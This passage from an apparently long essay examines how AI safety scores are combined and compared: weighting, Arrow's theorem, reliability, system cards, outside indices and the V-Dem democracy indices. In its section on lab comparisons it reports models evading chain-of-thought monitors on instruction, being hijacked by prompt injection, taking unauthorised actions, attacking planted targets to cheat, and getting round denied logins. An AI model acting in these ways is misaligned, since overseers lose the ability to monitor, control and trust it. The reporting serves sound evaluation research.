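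Even the second result wouldn't be enough to show that safety is a contested concept, because two unrelated attributes would produce the same pattern of scores. For example, tests of bomb-making would agree with each other, as would tests of copyright, but the two groups would disagree. To tell a contested concept from two separate attributes, researchers would have to study people as well as models. They could show informed people both definitions, both sets of scores and the replies on which the benchmarks differ, then check for ambiguity, factual mistakes and conflicts of interest. If some people were still not satisfied with reporting two scores, and kept arguing about which definition should decide whether a school can use the chatbot, that would be good evidence that the concept is contested.

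High agreement between benchmarks wouldn't rule out a contested concept either. On either definition of privacy, models that refuse almost nothing will come last and very cautious ones will probably come first. People with opposite views could then accept the same ranking for years, until a developer released a model that never reveals an address but encourages users to read their partners' messages.

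## Combining several harms into one safety score

When benchmarks measure different attributes, anyone who wants a single safety score has to combine them, usually with a weighted average. Suppose a city council is choosing an AI system to answer residents' questions and help with benefit applications. It has scores for three systems on two tests, where 1 is the best possible result. If the council gives resisting misuse a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and gives fair treatment the rest, the combined score is

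S = w × (misuse score) + (1 − w) × (fairness score)

| System | Resisting misuse | Fair treatment | S if w = 0.3 | S if w = 0.5 | S if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.880 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.810 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.610 | 0.650 | 0.710 |

A scores higher than B when 0.95w + 0.60(1 − w) is greater than 0.80w + 0.85(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 0.625. At w = 0.625, the council treats one point on misuse as worth one and two-thirds points on fairness. Someone who worries mainly about attacks might choose 0.8 and call A safer, while someone who worries mainly about discrimination might choose 0.3 and call B safer. They can agree on all six test scores and disagree only about the weight.

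Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the scores are scaled and how many tests cover each harm. Suppose random guessing would score 0.50 on the fairness test, and the evaluator rescales the results so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. A's fairness score falls to 0.20 and B's to 0.70. A now needs a weight above 0.77 to win, although neither system has changed. The choice of tests can also introduce an unintended weight. If a benchmark contains six tests of misuse and two of fairness, a plain average gives misuse a weight of 0.75. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that averaging treats all metrics as the same kind of thing, and offers ways to rank systems by users' own preferences instead.

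### What people can say without agreeing on weights

C ranks below both A and B at every weight because it does worse than both on each test. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, so dominance gives a partial ranking, with C last and the order of A and B left open.

Philosophers have studied this problem for words like "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, object that a rule based only on dominance leaves far too many pairs unranked. More pairs go unranked as the number of dimensions grows. If a coin toss decided which of two systems did better on each test, one would dominate the other half the time with two tests, but only about one time in 500 with ten.

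People can rank more pairs if they agree on a range of weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden count a comparison as determinately true when it holds on every admissible way of combining the dimensions. If every councillor puts w between 0.3 and 0.6, they all consider B safer than A and don't need to agree on the exact number. If their weights run from 0.5 to 0.8, they will disagree about A and B, as people in Väyrynen's example disagree about which of two days was more painful.

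### Arrow's theorem

The council might hope to avoid weights by finding a rule that uses only the order of the systems on each test. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voters face a serious obstacle here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, no procedure for combining individual preferences meets a few plausible conditions, except in the very simplest cases. D’Ambrosio and Hedden restate the theorem with dimensions in place of voters. Applied to safety, the conditions are:

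- **Order only.** The rule uses the order of the systems on each dimension. It ignores the size of the gaps and makes no comparisons between one dimension's scale and another's.
- **A full ranking.** The rule ranks every pair, without contradictions. If A is at least as safe as B, and B as C, then A is at least as safe as C.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any combination of scores.
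- **Weak Pareto.** If A is better than B on every dimension, A is safer overall.
- **Independence.** The ranking of A and B depends only on their own scores, not on C's.
- **No dictator.** No single dimension decides every comparison in which it separates two systems.

With at least two dimensions and three systems, no rule can meet all six.

Two dimensions, misuse and fairness, are enough to show why. Suppose a rule ranks A above B whenever A is better on misuse and B is better on fairness. Now suppose the scores change so that the order on misuse, from best to worst, is A, B, C, and B is best on fairness. A ranks above B by assumption, and B ranks above C because it is better on both dimensions. So A must rank above C, even if C scores higher than A on fairness. By independence, A must rank above C whenever it is better on misuse, whatever the fairness scores are. Repeating the argument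 for other pairs makes misuse a dictator. If the rule instead ranks B above A in the first case, the same argument makes fairness the dictator, and ranking them equal leads to a contradiction.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in real benchmark results, though for capability and efficiency, not safety. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and output length. If the better model is the one that wins on most metrics, the ranking is circular. A search over sets of three metrics found circular rankings in 51 of 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids this problem but violates independence. On world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate model, reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5.

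These problems depend on how much the metrics conflict. When Gordienko and colleagues used three versions of accuracy, majority voting always gave a consistent ranking. With one accuracy metric plus speed and length, it did so 81% of the time. They think unrestricted domain is an unreasonable condition for benchmarks, because metrics behave in systematic ways. For example, suppose three chatbots range from cautious to permissive. The cautious one does best at refusing harmful requests, the permissive one at answering harmless ones, and the middle one at redirecting people in distress. If chatbots score lower on each test the further they are from its winner, majority voting gives a consistent ranking with the middle chatbot first.

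But majority voting gives every test one vote. A test of rudeness would count as much as a test of help with nerve agents, and a benchmark builder could triple the influence of fairness by splitting the fairness test into three. D'Ambrosio and Hedden make the general point that the reason for treating voters equally, which is fairness to them, doesn't apply to dimensions.

### When the scales are comparable

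A weighted average avoids the result of Arrow's theorem because it violates the condition that only order counts. It also uses the size of the gaps, such as A's lead of 0.15 over B on misuse and its deficit of 0.25 on fairness. This makes sense only if the gaps are meaningful on each scale and the council can compare gaps across scales. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report that, if so, weighted sums can meet all the other conditions. But infinitely many sets of weights would do this, so comparable scales make a ranking possible but don't show which ranking is right.

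Test scores often look more comparable than they are. One point on the misuse test may mean that a system refused one more request in every 100 on a particular list, while one point on the fairness test may mean that it treated one more pair of applicants alike. To put both on one scale of harm, the council would have to decide how many unfair refusals of benefits are as bad as one successful fraud. The victims are also different people. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* shows that when each person's welfare has several dimensions, attractive ways of combining them depend on comparisons across dimensions as well as between people.

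Some harms may be measured on different types of scale. An evaluator might have a count of injuries, where ten is twice as many as five, and a judge model's ratings from 1 to 5, where 4 is worse than 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, describe two obvious responses. The evaluator can use only the ranking of the injury counts, which discards information, or treat the ratings as amounts, which is arbitrary. A further impossibility theorem, due to Anna Khmelnitskaya, seems to rule out any acceptable method for combining such scales. Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too strict a view of measurement, so overall comparisons may still be possible, but they don't recommend a particular method.

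### How reliable an average is

Even if everyone accepted the weights, the average might depend too much on which tests the evaluator used. Gringras examined this by scoring 60,112 responses from six models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model worked in four set-ups: answering directly, reasoning in steps with simple tools, revising its answer after a critic's review, and splitting the question into parts before combining the results.

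Gringras then calculated a generalizability coefficient, which estimates how far differences between models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and set-ups. In simplified form,

G = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance from lasting differences between models, and E is the variance that arises because models do relatively better on some benchmarks or in some set-ups than in others. G is 1 if the averages reflect only lasting differences and 0 if they reflect none.

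The estimated coefficient was 0.251, so E was about three times as large as V. Averaging over more tests reduces E. Gringras projected a coefficient of 0.51 for a design with 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups, but E would still be about as large as V.

However, the 95% interval around 0.251 runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from useless to quite good for predicting which model would do better on other safety benchmarks. The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation covers only five models, as one lacked valid sycophancy results, and 60,000 responses can't make up for that. The estimate also depended heavily on which data were included. It rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and fell to 0 when Gringras used the data from before the exclusions, and both intervals still started at 0. The projection of 0.51 is based on the same uncertain estimates.

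Neither a company nor a critic can therefore cite this study to show whether a composite index is reliable. Gringras concludes that a single score is not currently a defensible basis for deciding whether to release a model. That seems right, because whoever relies on the score should have to show that it works.

A high coefficient wouldn't settle the choice of weights either. The calculation treats the four benchmarks as a sample from a larger pool of safety tests. If nearly every test in that pool measured refusal, models might rank in the same order on all of them, and the average would be reliable but ignore fairness. A council that cares about exactly these four attributes also has no reason to treat a model's uneven results across them as error.

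Combining capability scores may be easier to justify than combining safety scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found evidence of a general ability alongside abilities specific to each benchmark. They still warn that a composite score, though convenient, hides assumptions that people rarely check. A single general quality is less likely for safety, given the evidence that even refusal involves several attributes.

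### Profiles, minimums and ranges

A profile reports each result separately. Gringras proposes a table with one row for each safety property and one column for each set-up, and deliberately leaves out an overall score. This shows differences that an average would hide. When models had to split questions into parts, the average sycophancy result rose by only 0.4 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A customer planning to use either model that way would need to know this. However, readers still have to weigh the results themselves, and a long table does little to help.

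Minimum thresholds prevent good scores on several harms from offsetting a terrible score on another. A system with a perfect score on nine harms and zero on the tenth still averages 0.90. *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives* discusses the same problem with health, where a life-threatening disease makes someone unhealthy however well they are otherwise. Multiplying the scores is another solution, since a zero on any harm makes the product zero. Thresholds are simpler to explain, and they suit people who treat preventing a catastrophe as a requirement.

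But the choice of minimums also reflects a conception of safety. Only B passes if the council requires 0.70 on both tests, whereas only A passes if it requires 0.90 on misuse and 0.50 on fairness. Minimums are also poor at ranking. If the minimum is 0.70 on both tests, a system that scores 0.71 on each gets the same result as one that scores 0.99 on each. Minimums work best for deciding whether a system is acceptable, and the council can then use another method to choose among those that pass.

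The evaluator can also publish the range of weights over which each system wins. For the council, the evaluator would report that B is safer than A if misuse gets a weight below 0.625, that A is safer above it, and that C never wins. Readers with different conceptions of safety can all use this. The evaluator should also show how errors in the scores affect the switching point. If A's true fairness score could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, the switching point could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.57. B wins over 62.5% of the range, but that doesn't make it 62.5% likely to be safer, because nobody has shown that every weight is equally reasonable. With ten harms, the ranges become hard to describe, so an evaluator might have to show the results for a few named sets of weights.

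### Why people still want one ranking

The best argument for a single score is that people have to make decisions. Hedden and Nebel observe that we often want to know which policy is best overall, not just in each respect. The council can install only one system. If it chooses A based on these two scores, it has in effect given misuse a weight of at least 0.625, even if nobody wrote it down. Publishing the weight would at least let residents object to it. People who build indices of democracy and health also have to choose weights, despite lasting disputes about both concepts. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that established methods for analysing benchmarks usually aim for one complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem.

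Many decisions don't need a complete ranking. A regulator that licenses systems may need only a set of minimum standards, and a buyer needs only the best option. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking first for a model that beats every other in majority comparisons. If there isn't one, the buyer can make a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it, then choose by what matters most for the intended use. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tasks. Forty gave a consistent ranking, 21 had a clear winner but no consistent ranking, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

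The argument from decisions also supports letting whoever makes the decision choose the weights. The council can set the weights for its residents and answer to those residents for the result. A developer that publishes one safety score for all its customers is choosing the weights for customers who could reasonably want different systems. For example, a chemical supplier would pick A and a mortgage lender would pick B.

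## Comparing the safety of models from different laboratories

The city council had scores for all three systems on the same two tests. But buyers of AI models usually have to rely on system cards, documents in which each laboratory describes a new model's safeguards and the tests it chose to run. Reuel notes in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that companies use benchmark tables to compare their models' skills with those of competitors. These tables are less helpful for comparing safety. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the test result it offered in support compared the model only with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

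### What a fair comparison needs

Two safety scores are comparable when the difference between them reflects the models rather than the measurement method. The evaluators must first share a systematized concept, so that their scores measure the same thing. They also need the same prompts and the same scorer, since changing the scorer alone can move a model several places in a ranking.

Comparing models on identical prompts can still be unfair. Suppose models X and Y each mishandle 100 out of 10,000 possible requests, with no overlap. If X's developer builds a test from X's failures, X will score 0% and Y 100%, although they fail equally often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with a milder form of this problem. OpenAI built its main set of difficult prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly. Its fixed set of jailbreaks came from attacker models instructed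 to break past GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expects older models to score lower. Such tests are a sensible way to check whether a company has fixed known faults, but a rival's model could do well on them just because it fails on different prompts.

The models also need comparable safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of one OpenAI model. Some had the full safeguards of the finished product, while others lacked the classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous biological content. One test asked for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused, while every version with full safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported this result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

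An evaluator could therefore have truthfully reported either that the model almost never refused such requests or that it always refused them. A customer needs the second result, but the first matters more to someone who worries that thieves might steal the model and remove its filters.

Sometimes it isn't clear which model is being compared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's post about the previous version, reports that Fable's safeguards hand some tasks to a different model. These safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, on tasks unrelated to hacking. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack on the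 product ran on the substitute model. A score for Fable therefore reflects both models and the filter that chooses between them.

Evaluators should also state how uncertain their results are. A model that fails 30 out of 500 prompts has a 50% higher observed failure rate than one that fails 20, but their true failure rates may be equal. If the prompts are independent random samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, which includes zero. Reuel says almost all benchmarks fail to separate this kind of noise from a real result.

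### What each laboratory calls safe

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, being "broadly safe" means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of its development. Anthropic discusses ordinary harm to people mainly under ethics. So a chatbot that gives a sick person bad advice might be behaving unethically, or just incompetently, without being unsafe in this sense.

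The 2025 text of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, divides the risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, so a careless mistake and a criminal's request are both safety problems. But OpenAI often uses a narrower definition when it measures safety. In the GPT-6 Astra card, a "safe completion" is one that OpenAI's safety policies do not disallow. If the company relaxed a policy, the same reply could change from unsafe to safe.

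These definitions lead to different judgements of Astra. OpenAI found that it breaks restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles harmful requests better. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Someone who equates safety with obeying the policies will conclude that Astra is safer. The comparison is harder for someone who cares mainly about human oversight, because Astra seems less likely to misbehave but harder to catch if it does.

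Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things under the name "alignment". When Anthropic announced Mythos 5 in June 2026, its measure of misaligned behaviour included cooperating with a user's misuse as well as deceiving people. OpenAI's alignment tests for Astra mostly concern deception and overstepping limits, and OpenAI reports jailbreaks separately. A model that never deceives anyone but helps fraudsters would do badly on Anthropic's measure and could do well on OpenAI's.

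The laboratories also divide up dangerous capabilities differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as its three tracked categories. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and devotes about 11 pages to whether the model has reached a critical level of harmful manipulation. Anthropic's November card covers topics including influence campaigns, escapes from test environments and the model's welfare, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

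Companies that use the same risk categories may still define the levels differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. These ratings describe what a model could do, so a lower cybersecurity rating at another company could mean that its model is less capable at hacking or that the company set a higher threshold. Thresholds can also be vague. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, complains that Anthropic didn't make clear what biology results would cross its next threshold.

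### Figures that look comparable

Comparing the precise numbers in system cards can go badly wrong, even for models from one company, as the GPT-6 Astra card shows. OpenAI tested whether four of its models would take unauthorised actions, such as making purchases or disclosing data, while working in realistic office software. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user for permission.

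| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Sol does slightly better than Luna without the policy and slightly worse with it, though both differences could be noise. With the policy, Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from 15.4 points to 5. If a rival published only a figure of 10% for its own model, readers couldn't tell whether that model was better or worse than Sol without knowing whether the rival had used such a policy.

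The number of attempts matters just as much. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried to hijack Astra with prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, against 27.0% for Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

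1 − (1 − p)^k

which gives a p of about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to work, so this is only a rough conversion. But a rival that reported a 2% success rate for single attempts could have a model about as easy to hijack as Sol, although its figure looks better than Astra's 8.5%. On OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, which averages over individual queries, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time.

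Scores on a shared public benchmark aren't always comparable. HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to test the quality and safety of health advice, tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. The adjustment raises Astra's score from 56.9 to 58.3 and moves it from third of five models, behind Terra and GPT-5.5, to first. The adjustment is reasonable, because padding an answer doesn't make it safer, but comparing Astra's adjusted score with another company's raw score would be misleading.

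The same benchmark can also serve different purposes. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses ExploitGym to measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI took some of ExploitGym's hardest problems and planted an extra target in the surrounding test equipment, to see whether a model that was stuck would cheat by attacking it. Anthropic's test measures skill and OpenAI's measures restraint, so a high score on one is little guide to the other.

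OpenAI's two accounts of Sol's cheating don't quite match. The announcement says that Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. The system card says that it mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort. Different effort settings or ways of counting could explain the difference. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. If a company's scores aren't comparable from one card to the next, there is little reason to expect them to be comparable with a competitor's.

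### When two laboratories swapped models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed. In August both published reports titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were about as well aligned as its own or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. The favorable finding about o3 and o4-mini is more convincing from Anthropic than it would have been from OpenAI, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor.

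OpenAI's test of hallucination, the tendency to state false things, shows how a definition can decide the result. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models declined much less often and made more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 medical questions and gets three wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. The first misleads fewer people, but the second gives 60 people a correct answer instead of 27, which could matter a lot to someone who has nobody else to ask.

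The exercise met some of the conditions for a fair comparison, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same tests. But each laboratory knew its own models far better than its competitor's, and may have spent months improving them on similar tests. Neither claimed an exact like-for-like comparison. Exchanging tests alone also couldn't produce a definition of safety that both accepted, and each company's results still reflected its own concerns.

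### Grades from outside

An outside organisation can give every company's models the same test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released AILuminate in December 2024 to do this. Version 1.0 covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and weapons that kill indiscriminately. MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret and uses a common automated scorer. It grades each system from Poor to Excellent by comparing its rate of unacceptable replies with that of a reference based on openly available models. This comes much closer to a fair comparison than a pair of system cards does.

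It also defines safety, in version 1.0, as not giving unacceptable replies to single written prompts about those 12 hazards. A model that refused everything could earn an excellent grade, and a model that deceived its monitors while working as an agent wouldn't lose any marks for it. The grades are also relative, since "Good" means roughly as good as the reference models, and that might not be good enough for a school.

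The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies rather than models. For the summer 2025 edition, a panel of experts reviewed 33 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company scored above D for existential safety, which concerns a company's plans for controlling AI much more capable than people.

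This index is broader than AILuminate and gives catastrophe a large place, as one would expect from an institute that works on existential risk. People who share the institute's concerns will find the index more useful as a result. But an evaluator who thinks companies should be judged by what their products do today could accept all of its evidence and still reject the grades. A hospital can't use these grades to choose a model, because the index grades companies, and one company may sell both a carefully tested model and a carelessly tested one.

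### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies and found that the correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. They sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories, then divided the disagreement into differences in which categories an agency includes (scope), how it scores each category (measurement), and how much each category counts (weight).

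In a simplified example with invented numbers, one rater gives an AI company 90 for preventing misuse and 70 for avoiding bias, and averages them to get 80. Another rater gives the same company 80 for preventing misuse, 50 for avoiding bias and 10 for protecting whistleblowers. It weights these scores at 40%, 20% and 40%, for a total of 46.

| Change from the first rating to the second | Rating | Effect |
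|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | |
| Use the second rater's scores for misuse and bias | 65 | measurement: −15 |
| Count misuse twice as heavily as bias | 70 | weight: +5 |
| Add the protection of whistleblowers | 46 | scope: −24 |

The size of each effect depends partly on the order of the steps. Berg and colleagues, who used a more careful statistical method on many firms, attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. So the agencies disagreed mostly because they scored the same categories differently, although people who argue about such ratings often focus on the weights.

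AILuminate and the AI Safety Index also disagree about Google and OpenAI, partly because the AILuminate result depends on which model represents Google. In the first AILuminate grades that MLCommons published, Google's small Gemma 2 model got Very Good and OpenAI's GPT-4o got Good, which suggests that Google was ahead, while the index put OpenAI ahead. But Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same AILuminate grade as GPT-4o. The two sets of ratings also came out about seven months apart.

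The remaining difference probably comes mainly from scope. AILuminate has no category for a company's governance or its plans for superintelligence, which make up much of the index. The two also measure current harms differently, because the index relied on other organisations' benchmarks, including some from Stanford. Weighting contributes as well, since current harms are only one of the index's six areas.

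Nobody can tell from a few letter grades what percentage of the difference each of these explains. But the Future of Life Institute could find out more by replacing its benchmarks on current harms with AILuminate's results and changing nothing else. Any change in the grades would then be due to measurement. If it also published grades for current harms alone, readers could see how much of the remaining difference came from the other five areas.

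Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect," in which an agency with a good opinion of a firm overall tended to score it higher in individual categories. A similar effect could influence the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers know which company they are grading and may already have a view of it. AILuminate's automated scorer is less exposed to this problem, though it can make other mistakes.

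### A simulated company network

A narrow test avoids much of this trouble. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models took over its most difficult network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

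The tested model either gains control of the network or doesn't, so people with rival conceptions of safety can accept the result, and no judge model has to decide whether a reply was harmful. The institute has no model of its own to sell, and it can give any company's model the same network, tools and budget.

Fair comparisons still require testing models under the same conditions. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. That network was easier, so the two results don't show whether OpenAI's models are better at hacking than Anthropic's. The tests of the Astra models also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. If the institute corrects the error before it tests another company's model, that model will face a harder task.

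The institute switched the safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what a criminal could do with the product on sale. It also doesn't show whether a model would attack a network without being asked, or how it treats a user in distress. Security teams want models that can break into networks, so a higher score isn't always bad news. The institute has measured one part of the risk well, but anyone who wants to call one model safer than another still has to account for the other parts.

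### Training to the test

One objection to shared tests is that companies will train their models to pass them. If every buyer looked at AILuminate grades, a developer could teach its model to avoid the benchmark's 12 hazards when answering single prompts and neglect its behaviour in long conversations.

Training to a test isn't always bad. OpenAI's updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request on the task where SecureBio had found a weakness, as a tester would hope. But that task is now poor evidence of how the model handles similar requests, because OpenAI knew about the failure when it made the update. SecureBio would need new requests to find out whether the improvement extends beyond the ones it had reported.

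Testers can make this kind of training harder. MLCommons hides many of its prompts. OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, and wrote some of its alignment tests only after Astra had finished training. One of these measured how often models tried to get round an obstacle such as a denied login. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. But outsiders can't inspect hidden prompts for mistakes, and scores on new prompts are harder to compare with last year's.

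The objection also applies to private tests. A laboratory that writes its own tests knows what is in them and can drop the ones that make its model look bad. It can also more easily train its model to pass them than a competitor tested on hidden prompts could, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

The other objection is that a common test imposes one conception of safety on everybody. This is a serious problem for a general grade. If governments bought only models with a top grade from AILuminate, companies would have a strong reason to treat its 12 hazards as the whole of safety, and a laboratory that cared more about human oversight would get no credit for it. Researchers on bias could make the same complaint about a single index of catastrophic risk.

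The objection is weaker against common tests with narrow names. A company can take part in a test of resistance to prompt injection without agreeing that this is what safety means, and it can publish extra tests for whatever it thinks the common ones miss. Someone still has to choose which common tests to run first, and that choice will favour some concerns over others, especially those that are easy to measure. A hospital can reduce the problem by asking every supplier to put its product through the same few tests of medical advice, under the conditions in which the hospital's patients would use it.

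## How democracy and health are measured despite disputed definitions

For more than 50 years, political scientists have rated how democratic countries are, and health researchers compare how much illness different countries have. Neither group has agreed on a definition of what it measures. People who evaluate AI can borrow some of their methods and avoid some of their mistakes.

Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu (2006), in *Essentially contested concepts*, accept Gallie's view that democracy is essentially contested, but describe long periods in which researchers agreed on a narrower meaning and built on each other's work. Joseph Schumpeter thought "the will of the people" was too vague to use, so he defined democracy as a method in which politicians compete for votes. Robert Dahl later reserved "democracy" for an ideal government that responds almost completely to all its citizens, and used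 "polyarchy" for the real institutions that come closest, such as fair elections and free expression. Researchers could then measure polyarchy without claiming to have settled what democracy is.

This didn't end the dispute. Critics complained that a definition based on procedures left out economic and social equality, and the people who used it knew this and kept it anyway. But their definition made it clear which part of democracy they were studying.

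### Five indices of democracy

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, cite Gallie and call democracy an "essentially contested term". They found seven principles of democracy in the literature and publish a full index for five of them:

- electoral: citizens choose their rulers in regular elections, as in Dahl's polyarchy;
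- liberal: courts, the legislature and civil liberties protect people from the state and from the majority;
- participatory: citizens take part in politics directly as well as by voting;
- deliberative: politicians and citizens discuss decisions respectfully and give reasons;
- egalitarian: inequalities of wealth, health or education don't stop people from using their political rights.

The other two principles are that a majority should be able to carry out its will and that it must not disregard minorities. Coppedge and colleagues found no defensible way to measure either fully, so they offer only partial measures.

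The electoral index combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (E).

Electoral index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4)

Suppose a country is perfect except that its elections are mostly rigged, so that C is 0.2. Multiplying the components gives 0.2, the weighted average gives 0.8, and the index is halfway between them at 0.5. Coppedge and colleagues multiply because universal suffrage matters little if the opposition can't run for office, and they average because one freedom can partly make up for the lack of another. Swiss women, for example, couldn't vote in national elections before 1971, but unlike people in Mussolini's Italy, they could protest and read a free press. Coppedge and colleagues had no strong reason to prefer either method, so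 they gave them equal weight. They also tried several other formulas, whose results correlated with theirs at between 0.94 and 0.99.

Each of the other four indices combines the electoral score (P) with a component for its own principle (H):

Index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × H + 0.5 × P^1.585 × H

Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect score on the other component gets an overall score of exactly 0.5. Two hypothetical countries with the same electoral score of 0.8 show why separate indices are useful.

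| | Liberal component | Participatory component | Liberal index | Participatory index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Country Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Someone who cares most about protection from the state will call X more democratic, while someone who cares most about participation will choose Y, and both can use V-Dem's data. However, V-Dem doesn't accommodate every view of democracy. Its researchers would not call a country without elections democratic "in any sense", so the electoral score affects all five indices. None of the indices suits someone who thinks that wide participation could make a country democratic without elections.

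AI evaluators could do the same by publishing separate indices for resistance to mass-casualty misuse, treatment of vulnerable users, and fairness. They would also have to decide whether any requirement belongs in all three. Refusing to help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people is a plausible candidate, since hardly anyone would call a model safe that didn't refuse.

Such indices would be harder to keep up to date than V-Dem, which updates its data once a year. Annual updates are frequent enough for countries, but Anthropic published system cards for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. An annual safety index would mostly describe models that their developers had already replaced.

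### How V-Dem combines experts' ratings

Much of V-Dem's data comes from experts, usually about five for each question about a country. One question is whether an election was free from violence by people other than the government and its agents. Experts answer on a scale from 0 (widespread violence) to 4 (none). Each answer has a description, but one expert may still choose "somewhat" where another would choose "not really" for the same level of violence.

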